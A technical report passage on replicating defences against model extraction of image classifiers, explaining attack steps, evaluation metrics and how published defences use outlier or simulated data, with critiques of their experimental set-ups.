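# Replicating defences against model extraction: auxiliary data, variation between runs and small gaps

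## Model extraction, its defences and the data they rely on

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack on a machine-learning model that its owner offers as a service. The attacker cannot inspect the model's weights but can send it inputs and read its outputs. With a large number of these input-output pairs, the attacker can often train a second model that does much the same job. The owner paid to collect data, label it and train on it, while the attacker pays for queries. Besides theft, *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a private copy on which to prepare another attack, such as finding images that fool the original.

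Papers on model extraction use different names for the same models. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey, lists eight other names for what it calls the target model and eleven for the copy. In this report, the victim model is the one that the attacker queries and copies, and the clone model is the copy. Many papers call the clone a "substitute", "student" or "surrogate", but some defence papers use "surrogate" for a network that the defender trains to imitate the attacker. Image classifiers are the most common target. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) gathered 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, and 47 of them attack image classifiers.

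### The attack, step by step

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) illustrates extraction with a classifier that names dog breeds and an attacker who has only cat pictures. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the classifier knows three breeds: beagle, poodle and husky.

The attacker starts by choosing a query set, the inputs to send to the victim. Inputs from the same source as the victim's training data are in-distribution. Inputs from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD), such as dog photos from elsewhere on the web, the cat photos, or images made by a generator. Papers don't always classify queries the same way. If an owner trains on half of a public dataset and the attacker queries with the other half, some papers count the attacker's half as original data and others do not. The choice of query set can make a large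 difference to the clone's accuracy. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) reports that a clone of an undefended classifier of photos in 100 categories reached 64.5 per cent accuracy when the queries had related content, and 55.5 per cent when they were unrelated.

The simplest attacks fix the query set in advance and send it in random order. Others choose each batch based on earlier answers, or start from a few real images and alter them repeatedly. All of them have a query budget, the maximum number of inputs the attacker may send. Attacks that use real images mostly stay at or below 50,000 queries, while those that use generated images often need millions. A clone may stop improving well before the attacker reaches the budget.

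Next the attacker collects the victim's answers. Suppose the victim returns 0.7 for husky, 0.2 for beagle and 0.1 for poodle on a cat photo. The full list of probabilities is a soft label, and the top class alone, "husky", is a hard label. The soft label is wrong about the cat, but it shows that the victim places the image nearest to husky and closer to beagle than to poodle. Clones trained on soft labels are generally better than those trained on hard labels because soft labels contain this extra information about how the victim divides up images.

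Then comes training. The attacker adjusts the clone until its outputs on the query set match the answers, typically by minimising the cross-entropy

$$H(y, f(x)) = -\sum_i y_i \log f(x)_i,$$

where $y$ is the victim's answer on input $x$ and $f(x)$ is the clone's. If the clone gives the cat photo 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss is about 1.15. It bottoms out at about 0.80, when the clone's probabilities equal the victim's. The method is the same as knowledge distillation, which companies use to compress their own large models into small ones. The difference is that nobody gave the attacker permission.

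*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) divides the attack into these three steps. A researcher needs a fourth, which is to measure the clone on the victim's test set: dog photos with known breeds, not cats. Clone accuracy is the share of them that the clone gets right. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share on which the clone and the victim give the same top class, right or wrong. For $N$ test images with true labels $y_i$, a victim $f$ and a clone $\hat f$, where each model's output is now its top class,

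$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big).$$

Clones with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they agree with the victim. Suppose the victim classifies 900 of 1,000 test photos correctly. One clone repeats all 100 of the victim's mistakes and adds 50 of its own. Another gets those 100 photos right but misclassifies 150 that the victim got right. Both clones are 85 per cent accurate, but the first agrees with the victim on 95 per cent of the photos and the second on 75 per cent. A thief who wants a working dog classifier has no reason to prefer either, but someone preparing a further attack on the victim wants the first, because it shares the victim's mistakes.

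Oliynyk and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting both measures alongside the victim's own accuracy, since an extracted model with 85 per cent accuracy comes closer to matching a victim at 90 per cent than one at 99. They also recommend keeping predefined test sets intact, because using part of one for the attack undermines comparison with earlier work, especially when differences are small.

### What a defence changes and what it costs

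To judge a defence, a researcher runs the same attack twice, once against the defended victim and once against an undefended baseline. The clone gap is the clone's accuracy when the attack targets the baseline minus its accuracy when the attack targets the defended model, in percentage points. A positive gap means the defence helped. If the dog-breed clone reaches 85 per cent without the defence and 82 per cent with it, the gap is 3 points.

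The clone's accuracy means little without the defence's effect on utility, which is the victim's accuracy for ordinary users. Many defences lower it. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's formulation, the defender makes the clone's accuracy as low as possible while keeping the victim's accuracy on in-distribution inputs above a threshold. Most defences have a setting that trades clone accuracy against utility, so each produces a curve, and two defences (or a defence and its replication) are comparable only at matching utility.

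Accuracy also misses some of the harm a defence does to users. A defence that changes the probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35 leaves husky as the top class, so measured accuracy doesn't change, but a user who needed to know how confident the classifier was loses nearly all of that information. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also track the $\ell_1$ distance between the clean and altered answers, which is the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. Changing 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 gives a distance of 0.4, where the maximum is 2.

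Defences work in roughly three ways. Some detect suspicious queries, for instance by keeping each user's history and looking for patterns that ordinary customers do not produce. Detection alone does not stop extraction. The provider must then block the account or make extraction harder, as *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) does by requiring more computation from users whose queries reveal more about the model. An attacker who spreads queries over several accounts, or sends ordinary photographs, is harder to spot.

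Other defences alter the model's answers. The simplest returns only the hard label. Others add a calculated distortion to the probabilities or give wrong answers to queries that look out-of-distribution. If the top class never changes, utility measured as accuracy is unaffected, but the attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the top class. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) concludes that no current preventive defence of image classifiers stops attackers who use only labels, but it tested few defences for such a broad conclusion.

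A third approach is to train the victim model so that its outputs on unfamiliar inputs give a clone little to learn from, as in *Isolation and Induction* (2023). Real systems mix the approaches, and Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence uses all three: special training, a detector, and false answers for whatever the detector flags. Surveys also classify defences differently. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, put combined defences in their own class, while *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups detection with verification, separate from prevention. Watermarks and fingerprints instead help an owner prove after the fact that a suspect model is a copy, and according to *Attackers Can Do Better* they "can only serve as evidence".

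### Two roles for auxiliary data

Auxiliary data is any data outside the victim's training and test sets, but papers use the phrase for two different things. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses "auxiliary dataset" for the data that the attacker sends to the victim. Kariyappa and Qureshi use almost the same words for images that the defender adds while training the victim. A replicator therefore has to check which meaning each paper intends.

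The attacker's auxiliary data is the query set, and the defender's is the outlier set. The defender must usually prepare the victim to behave differently on attack queries before any attack has happened, with no sample of those queries. So the defender picks a stand-in for them, a collection of images that are not dogs, and trains or tunes the defence on that.

Suppose the outlier set is a collection of cat photos, and training pushes the victim towards giving each class a probability of one third on all of them. The researcher then plays the attacker and uses the same cat photos as queries. The answers carry almost no information, so the clone is poor and the clone gap is large. But the defence has been tested on the inputs it was trained on, which is the same kind of mistake as grading a classifier on its training set. An attacker with fox photos might get confident, useful answers, and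 the published gap does not measure that case. Splitting the cat photos into two halves, one for each role, does not fix the problem, because the defender still knew exactly what kind of data the attacker would use. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* objects that defences trained on outliers presuppose knowledge of the attacker's data, which is hard to specify in advance, and that the choice of outliers can easily bias what the defence learns.

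For each victim, Kariyappa and Qureshi use different datasets as the outlier set and the query set. For a classifier of flowers, the outliers are indoor scenes and the queries come from ImageNet, a large general collection of photos. For handwritten digits, the outliers are Japanese characters and the queries are Latin letters. These last two sets are still similar, since both consist of small grey images of handwriting. It would take an experiment to tell whether the defence does as well against queries less like the outliers. Datasets can also overlap by accident. Oliynyk and colleagues (2025) advise attack researchers to check their query data against the victim's training and test sets, and the same check between the query set and the outlier set takes little effort.

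Sometimes the double use is deliberate. Mazeika and colleagues train a stand-in for the attacker's network on the attacker's own queries, arguing that a defender learns nothing else about the attacker. They state this openly, and it is a reasonable assumption for an owner who watches the traffic. For simplicity, they also assume that all the queries arrive in one batch before the attacker starts training. This favours the defence, because a live service normally has to answer the first query before it has seen the last, and a replicator should test the assumption like any other.

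An outlier set cannot represent an attacker whose queries look like an ordinary customer's. Kariyappa and Qureshi rely on the observation that all the attacks they knew of sent out-of-distribution queries. Mazeika and colleagues reply that collecting queries close to the victim's training data may sometimes be easy. *Isolation and Induction* calls theft "generally inevitable" when the queries are close enough and the budget is sufficient, since the victim must serve honest users well on the same inputs. The claims made for a defence that relies on an outlier set therefore apply only to the kind of attacker its auxiliary data represents.

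### Reproduction and replication

A reproduction reruns the original code on the original data, while a replication tests the same claim with an independent implementation or under changed conditions. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) provides what is needed to reproduce its defence: source code and instructions for installing the environment, preparing the datasets, running the scripts and collecting the results.

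A reproduction can expose a missing setting or a published number that the code does not produce, but not a flaw in the code itself. If the original experiment used one dataset in both roles, the rerun will too, and it will show the same inflated gap. A replication can catch that flaw, but its failures are harder to interpret, because a vanished gap may mean that the claim is fragile or that the new implementation has a bug. This is a good reason to do the reproduction first, where the original code exists, and then change one thing at a time.

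The replicator must answer three questions. Does the published result recur when someone else repeats the experiment? Does it hold with a different query set, a different outlier set, or both? Is the clone gap larger than the noise, and large enough to matter?

Whether a gap is larger than the variation between runs and whether it is large enough to matter are separate questions, though people tend to confuse them. Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes them for one run. Changing the seed changes clone accuracy, with or without a defence. If clones of the dog classifier differ by 2 points from seed to seed, a 3-point gap from a single pair of runs is weak evidence that the defence works. With enough runs, a researcher could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a defence lowers clone accuracy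 by 0.3 points, but no owner would pay for so small a reduction. The replicator therefore has to choose a smallest meaningful gap, the clone gap below which the defence is not worth deploying, before seeing the results.

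## How defences use auxiliary data

To change a defence's auxiliary data, a replicator has to find every place where the defence uses it. The data usually appears in one term of a loss function. In some defences it also shapes a helper network, and some defences described as needing no outlier set use something else in its place.

Most of the experiments use one of three kinds of attack. KnockoffNets sends the victim real images from another dataset. Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA) starts with a small number of the victim's training images, often 150, and repeatedly adds small changes to them, calculated from the clone's loss. In data-free attacks, the attacker has no real images and trains a generator network to make the queries.

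The same datasets also recur. MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothes), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) contain small greyscale images in the same format. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photos 32 pixels wide, in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet-1k has over a million photos in 1,000 classes, and TinyImageNet is a cut-down version with 200 classes.

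### Training a classifier to be unsure

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018 as a way to detect unusual inputs, adds one term to a classifier's ordinary training loss. Kariyappa and Qureshi write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[L(f(x'),U)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the victim, $D_{\text{in}}$ is its training data, and $x$ is a training image with the correct label $y$. $D_{\text{out}}$ is the outlier set and $x'$ is an image from it. $L$ is the cross-entropy, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset, and $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. $\lambda$ is the weight given to the outliers.

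Suppose the dog-breed classifier assigns its three breeds probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a cat photo in the outlier set. The cross-entropy against the uniform distribution is about 1.42. Its minimum is about 1.10, reached when each breed gets one third, so training to reduce this loss pushes the probabilities towards uniform. The loss is computed only on images in the outlier set, and whether the classifier also gives near-uniform probabilities for other images depends on how it generalises.

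Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, measured how well the flat answers work as a detector. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST with KMNIST as the outlier set, then estimated the AUROC, the probability that a random attack query looks more suspicious than a random honest one. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent and guessing scores 50 per cent. The AUROC was 91.7 per cent when the attacker sent EMNIST digits, but only 60.1 per cent for JBDA queries, which start out as real training images. Xie and colleagues conclude that the performance of such a detector depends largely on how closely the outlier set resembles the real queries.

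Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, Adaptive Misinformation, uses the flat answers to operate a switch. Besides the victim, the defender trains a second network $\hat f$ to be wrong. Its loss on a training image is $L(1-\hat f(x),y)$, which for a beagle photo equals $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that $\hat f$ gives to beagle. At $p=0.9$ the loss is about 2.30 and at $p=0.1$ it is about 0.11, so $\hat f$ learns to avoid the right breed. For each query the service then computes

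$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}},\qquad y'=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x),$$

where $y_{\max}$ is the victim's largest class probability, $\tau$ is a threshold, $\nu$ sets how sharply the switch turns, and $y'$ is the answer that the user receives. Kariyappa and Qureshi describe a gradual change from one network to the other, but they set $\nu$ to 1,000, which makes it almost a hard switch. With $\tau$ at 0.5, a query with $y_{\max}=0.51$ gets practically the true answer and one with $y_{\max}=0.49$ gets practically the false one.

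The outlier set is not used to train $\hat f$ and affects the defence only through $y_{\max}$, which outlier exposure lowers on images like the outliers. If the attacker's images differ enough from the outliers that the victim answers most of them with confidence, the switch stays off for those images and the attacker collects true answers. The defence may also give a customer a deliberately wrong breed if $y_{\max}$ for their badly lit photo of a beagle falls below the threshold.

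The threshold $\tau$ controls the trade-off between clone accuracy and utility. A replicator has to be careful with it because, by Kariyappa and Qureshi's formulas, raising $\tau$ catches more attack queries, although they write that lowering it does.

The Adaptive Misinformation paper's evidence that attack queries look unusual came from a CIFAR-10 classifier, which gave lower top probabilities to CIFAR-100 photos and JBDA queries than to its own test images. The paper's best-known result came from Flowers-17, a set of flower photos. At a victim accuracy of about 91 per cent, Adaptive Misinformation held the clone's accuracy to 14.3 per cent, while Prediction Poisoning, an older defence that distorts every answer, let it reach 63.6 per cent. The paper lists the flower classifier's original accuracy as 98.2 per cent, so this comparison was made after the victim had lost about 7 points. The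 abstract's claim of less than half a point of lost accuracy comes from a different setting on the trade-off curve between victim and clone accuracy.

They also considered an attacker who keeps only the confident answers, assuming those come from the real victim. They replied that the defender could sharpen the false answers or smooth the true ones until the two look alike, and that such an attacker would need many more queries because few would get true answers. This second point also depends on the outlier set, since few queries pass the detector only if the victim has learned to be unsure about the kind of image the attacker sends.

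### Training several classifiers to disagree

*Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) introduces a defence called the Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM). The defender uses the outlier set to train several classifiers that all do the real task well but give different answers on outliers, and sends each query to one of them. An attacker with out-of-distribution queries therefore collects labels with no consistent pattern for a clone to learn. EDM has no detector and no network trained to be wrong.

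To measure disagreement, they compare two members' probability lists by cosine similarity, written $\text{CS}$, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have no class in common. The natural target is the largest similarity between any two members. Gradient-based training handles a maximum badly because it is not smooth, so they use a smooth approximation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}},\;\tilde x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(f_i(x),y)+\lambda_D\log\!\!\sum_{1\le a<b\le N}\!\!\exp\big(\text{CS}(f_a(\tilde x),f_b(\tilde x))\big)\right].$$

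Here $f_1$ to $f_N$ are the members (five in the experiments), $x$ and $y$ are a training image and its label, $\tilde x$ is an outlier, and $\lambda_D$ weighs disagreement against accuracy. Only the second term uses the outlier set. If the outlier is a cat photo and three members assign a probability of 0.8 to husky, beagle and poodle respectively, each splitting the remaining 0.2 evenly between the other two breeds, every pair has a similarity of about 0.26 and the second term is about 1.36 before weighting. If all three assigned 0.8 to husky, it would be about 2.10.

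A hash function $H$ picks the member that answers, number $1+(H(x) \bmod N)$. If small changes to an image altered the hash, an attacker could send many variants of one image, reach all the members and average out their disagreement. So Kariyappa and colleagues built the hash from a small network that was trained on a secret classification task and whose output rarely changes when an image is rotated or recoloured. For the MNIST and FashionMNIST victims, the secret task was KMNIST, which was also the outlier set. A replicator who replaces KMNIST has to decide whether to replace it in one role or both, since these are different experiments.

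To isolate the outlier set's contribution, the paper compares the EDM with an ordinary ensemble of the same size, trained without the disagreement term. Under KnockoffNets with soft labels, clones of the MNIST victim reached 90.2 per cent accuracy with no defence, 88.0 with the ordinary ensemble and 51.3 with the EDM. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 85.4, 84.3 and 68.5. Nearly all of the protection therefore came from training on outliers, and switching between members added little by itself. Flowers-17 was an exception, where the ordinary ensemble reduced clone accuracy from 69.9 to 54.8, and the EDM reduced it to 30.2. The ordinary ensemble's results are also a reasonable guess at how much protection the defence gives when the disagreement doesn't carry over to the attacker's images.

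Kariyappa and colleagues argued that the disagreement does carry over, because the members also disagreed on the attacker's queries. This argument has a serious weakness for the CIFAR victims, because the outliers and the queries came from the same source. The outlier set was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photos, and the attacker queried the CIFAR-10 victim with CIFAR-100 images and the CIFAR-100 victim with CIFAR-10 images. Both CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of that collection. Unless the experimenters filtered them out, which their description of the set-up does not mention, the outlier set contained both the attacker's queries and the victim's training images. The collection is so large that training may rarely have drawn any one CIFAR image, but the test still does not show what happens when the outliers and queries come from different sources.

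An exact reproduction is also difficult because the collection's creators withdrew it in 2020. Later papers that test the EDM on CIFAR use TinyImageNet, which has a similar name but consists of images from ImageNet.

The EDM did little against JBDA. The clone of the CIFAR-10 victim reached 22.03 per cent accuracy without the defence and 22.01 with it, though a clone that inaccurate poses little threat either way. On FashionMNIST, where JBDA worked, the defence lowered the clone's accuracy only from 73.3 to 72.3 per cent. Kariyappa and colleagues explained that JBDA's queries are altered versions of real training images, on which the members mostly agree. They also tested an attacker who sends five altered copies of every image and averages the answers. This raised the accuracy of the CIFAR-100 clone from 41.2 to 51.0 per cent, against 53.0 with no defence. The attack needs five times as many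 queries but uses the same out-of-distribution images, so even a well-chosen outlier set doesn't rule it out.

### Putting a stand-in clone into the training

The defence in *Isolation and Induction*, which its authors call InI, also adds terms to the victim's loss. The difference is that the defender keeps a stand-in for the attacker's clone, $C$, with weights $\theta_C$, and computes what that clone would learn from the victim, $V$. The total loss has three parts:

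$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ben}}+\gamma_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}}+\gamma_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{ind}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ben}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on the victim's training data, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are weights.

The isolation term also uses only the victim's training data. Let $y$ be the correct label, $\tilde y$ the victim's answer, and $G$ the matrix of derivatives of the log of the clone's probabilities with respect to its weights. Then $y^{T}G$ is, apart from its sign, the gradient that the clone would follow if it learned from the correct label, and $\tilde y^{T}G$ is the one it would follow if it learned from the victim. Training lowers the cosine similarity between them:

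$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\text{CS}(\tilde y^{T}G,\;y^{T}G)\big].$$

The isolation term works against the ordinary loss, because a victim that gives the correct class a probability of 1 makes the two gradients identical, which gives the isolation term its highest possible value. In the experiments, such conflicts appeared during the first epochs, and PCGrad reduced them by removing from one gradient whatever part opposes another.

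The outlier set enters through the induction term,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ind}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ig}}+\beta\,\lVert\nabla_{\theta_C}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ig}}\rVert,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ig}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\text{KL}(C(x),V(x))\big].$$

$\text{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. $\beta$ is a weight. A clone learns by reducing its divergence from the victim. If the divergence on the queries is near zero and its gradient is small, the clone learns almost nothing from those queries.

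In InI's main experiments, the network standing in for the attacker stayed untrained, because training it alongside the victim was slow and unstable and either weakened the defence or reduced the victim's accuracy. An untrained network tends to give fairly flat probabilities for any input, so pulling the victim towards it on outliers is probably close to outlier exposure in practice. The paper presents InI as an advance on defences that merely make answers meaningless. The gradient terms are new, but the induction term's effect may depend less on modelling the attacker than the formula suggests.

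The notation for the outlier set is also inconsistent. The main text calls the set $D_{\text{out}}$ and states that it differs from the attacker's query set, $D_{\text{que}}$, but the pseudocode in the appendix draws the outlier images from $D_{\text{que}}$. A replicator who followed the pseudocode literally would train the defence on the attacker's queries.

The paper names separate datasets for the outlier set and the attack queries. The outlier set was KMNIST for the MNIST and FashionMNIST victims and TinyImageNet for the two CIFAR victims. KnockoffNets queried the MNIST victim with EMNIST letters, the FashionMNIST victim with EMNIST, and each CIFAR victim with the other CIFAR dataset.

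An ablation on CIFAR-10 tested the two terms separately. With soft labels, the clone scored 79.6 per cent with no defence, 78.4 with only the induction term, 75.2 with only the isolation term and 69.5 with both. The induction term, which uses outliers, therefore lowered the clone's score by about a point alone and by nearly 6 points when added to the isolation term. With hard labels, the induction term alone lowered the score from 69.6 to 65.9 per cent, a larger drop than the isolation term alone, which lowered it to 67.5.

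On CIFAR-100, InI cut the accuracy of a clone trained on soft labels from 50.9 to 9.7 per cent. The InI paper reports that the defence did poorly there against hard labels, where the clone reached 22.0 per cent, compared with 27.4 without a defence. Prediction Poisoning, Adaptive Misinformation and the EDM all held the hard-label clone lower, at 18.6, 16.0 and 20.5 per cent. An attacker can discard the probabilities and train on hard labels, so the fair figure for the defended victim is the better of the two clones. That reduces the gap from 41 points to 29. The reduction was larger on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a different network design. The soft-label clone fell from 82.4 to 15.2 per cent, but a hard-label clone of the defended victim still reached 66.4, which reduces the gap from 67 points to 16.

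This weakness probably applies to any defence that mainly flattens answers. A uniform target removes the model's confidence but does not itself change the ranking of the classes, so an attacker who keeps only the top class often gets the same label as before.

In the InI experiments, all three defences that use an outlier set did badly against JBDA with soft labels. On FashionMNIST, InI lowered the clone's accuracy only from 71.1 to 70.8 per cent. On MNIST, the clone of a victim with Adaptive Misinformation reached 81.2 per cent, compared with 73.0 for the clone of the undefended victim. The InI paper gives the same explanation that Kariyappa and colleagues gave for the EDM, that the queries stay close to the victim's own data.

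### Simulating the data

Two defences dispense with a real outlier set and simulate data instead, though they simulate different things.

In 2023 Wang, Shen and colleagues, in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*, proposed MeCo, which alters each query at random before the victim processes it. A small network $h$, with weights $\omega$, takes the image $x$ and fresh random noise $\epsilon$ and produces the alteration. The service returns $T(x+h_\omega(x,\epsilon))$, where $T$ is the victim. Identical queries can therefore get different answers. Training solves

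$$\min_{\theta_T,\,\omega}\;\sup_{\mu:\,\text{KL}(\mu\Vert\mu_0)\le\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\,L\big(T(x+h_\omega(x,\epsilon)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\lVert T(x+h_\omega(x,\epsilon))-T(x)\rVert_1\le\tau.$$

Here $\theta_T$ are the victim's weights, $\mu_0$ is the distribution of its training data, and $\mu$ is any distribution within a distance $\beta$ of it. "Sup" means taking the distribution with the highest loss. The constraint keeps the altered answers close to the clean ones, with $\tau$ now a cap instead of a detector's threshold. In practice the defender shifts a batch of training images a couple of steps towards higher loss, with an extra term that stops them bunching together, and trains on the result.

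MeCo simulates difficult honest queries but does not model the attacker's. Its objective keeps the alterations harmless near the training data, but no term rewards a large effect elsewhere, and a network that added nothing would satisfy the constraint. The defence works if the alterations happen to change the victim's answers more on attack queries than on honest ones, which a replicator can check by measuring the change on both. Wang and colleagues measured it on honest test images, where the average $\ell_1$ distance was 0.013 for MNIST, 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and 0.31 for CIFAR-100.

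There is a good reason to expect the alterations to hurt data-free attacks in particular. The attacker's generator needs to know which way to change an image to make it more useful, and without access to the victim's weights the attacker has to estimate this from pairs of queries:

$$\frac{\partial L_G}{\partial x}\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{L_G(x+\delta u_i)-L_G(x)}{\delta}\,u_i,$$

where $L_G$ is the generator's loss, $u_i$ is a random direction, $m$ is the number of directions and $\delta$ is a small step. Say $\delta$ is 0.001 and the loss really changes by 0.0001, a slope of 0.1. If MeCo's noise shifts the loss by another 0.01 between the two queries, the estimated slope comes out at about 10. Averaging over more directions helps, but each one costs a query.

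In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a soft-label attack with 20 million queries produced a CIFAR-10 clone with 87.4 per cent accuracy when the victim was undefended and 51.7 per cent when it used MeCo. With a hard-label attack, the clone's accuracy fell only from 84.7 to 76.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues also ran KnockoffNets and JBDA and found that MeCo becomes less effective as the queries get closer to the training data, because its training makes the alterations smallest there.

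*Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents AAUG, a defence that randomises the victim's weights instead of the queries. Training makes the random changes as large as possible on simulated out-of-distribution data and as small as possible on the training data. MeCo's objective has no such reward for large changes on out-of-distribution data, but adding it means AAUG needs an outlier set again, this time a simulated one. The simulated images have to resemble the queries an attacker's generator will send, or at least fall on the same side of the boundary the network learns. An attacker whose queries look more like the training data would get answers from nearly unchanged weights. The evaluation covered data-free attacks with soft and hard labels, so a replicator would want to add an attack that uses real photos.

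### Defences that claim to need no outliers

More recent papers object to the assumption behind outlier sets. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that owners now train large models on broad public data and that attackers may hold equally broad data, so a defender can no longer rely on an attacker's queries looking different from the training data. Defences without an outlier set avoid this assumption but still depend on others.

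Xie and colleagues' own defence, SAME, is a detector that learns only from the victim's data. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network that sees an image with parts hidden and learns to fill them in. An image unlike the training data should come back with more errors. That fails for JBDA, since lightly altered training images reconstruct well, so the defender also trains an auxiliary classifier on reconstructed images to imitate the victim's answers on the originals. The suspicion score is

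$$S(x)=\alpha\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\lVert F_V(x)-F_{\text{aux}}(\hat x)\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, $F_V$ is the victim, $F_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary classifier and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two parts.

SAME works only if honest queries reconstruct well, and the experiments test this in the easiest case. The honest queries came from MNIST and the KnockoffNets queries were digits from EMNIST, so both sets showed the same ten digits. The AUROC was 99.2 per cent. A detector that separates two collections of handwritten digits almost perfectly is probably responding to how the images were collected and prepared, so it might also flag an honest customer with a different scanner. Attack data could also be used to choose $\alpha$, because it's hard to weigh the two parts without some examples of attacks.

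The separation was much worse on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 queries. With 10,000 queries, the AUROC was 83.8 per cent, and a threshold that caught 95 per cent of attack queries also flagged 44 per cent of honest ones. For 6,000 queries, the paper gives 84.0 per cent in the results table but 92.5 per cent in the text, so a reproduction would have to establish which is right. Xie and colleagues report detection rates and the number of queries that get through, but no clone accuracies, so there is no clone gap to replicate.

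Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, judge accounts instead of single images. The argument is that an honest user may send one strange photo, but an attacker's whole stream is strange. Their detector, ADD, works on features, the numbers that the victim computes just before it chooses a class. For each class $c$ it stores the mean $\mu^r_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma^r_c$ of the features of the training images. It then takes the latest $N$ queries from an account, groups them by the class the victim assigns, and computes the mean $\mu^a_c$ and covariance $\Sigma^a_c$ of each group $X_c$. The score is

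$$\sum_{c}\frac{|X_c|}{N}\Big(\lVert\mu^r_c-\mu^a_c\rVert^2+\text{tr}\big[\Sigma^r_c+\Sigma^a_c-2(\Sigma^r_c\Sigma^a_c)^{1/2}\big]\Big).$$

The part in large brackets is the squared Fréchet distance between two bell-shaped distributions, and "tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, it is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If beagle photos in the training data have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on that feature, and an account's supposed beagles have 3.0 and 1.5, the squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The defence gives random labels to accounts with a high score.

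Mei and colleagues need no attack samples to set up their defence. Their "fundamental assumption" is that honest users' queries are, on the whole, closer in meaning to the training data than attackers' queries, and that the victim's features capture the difference. They tested the first half of this assumption harder than most. Besides ordinary test images, they used honest accounts that sent digits from another collection (USPS) to the MNIST classifier, or photos from STL-10 to the CIFAR-10 classifier. Some of these accounts sent images from only three of the classes. The attackers sent FashionMNIST and CIFAR-100 images. In the worst case, with a window of 16 queries and a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of honest windows, the defence also accepted 14.5 per cent of attack windows.

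Mei's and Xie's groups both report "FPR95", but they measure different errors. Xie's group treats attack queries as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of honest queries wrongly flagged. Mei's group treats honest queries as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of attack queries wrongly accepted.

An attacker who knows about ADD can mix in some images that resemble legitimate queries. Mei and colleagues simulated this by including genuine in-distribution images, up to 10 per cent of each window. With 5,000 such images, the mixed stream produced a CIFAR-10 clone with 89.3 per cent accuracy without a defence and 25.9 per cent with one. A clone trained on the 5,000 images alone reached 70.8 per cent. The defence passes by their criterion, because adding outside photos no longer improves the clone. But the attacker could send only the 5,000 images, and ADD would presumably treat that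 account as a legitimate customer's.

Cheng and colleagues' own defence, also called MISLEADER, does not try to tell attackers from customers at all. The owner replaces the original classifier $f_t$ with a new model $d$, which should agree with $f_t$ for users and be hard for a stand-in clone $f_s$ to imitate:

$$\min_{d}\,\max_{f_s}\;\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,L(f_t(x),d(x))-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tilde P}\,L(f_s(x),d(x))\Big].$$

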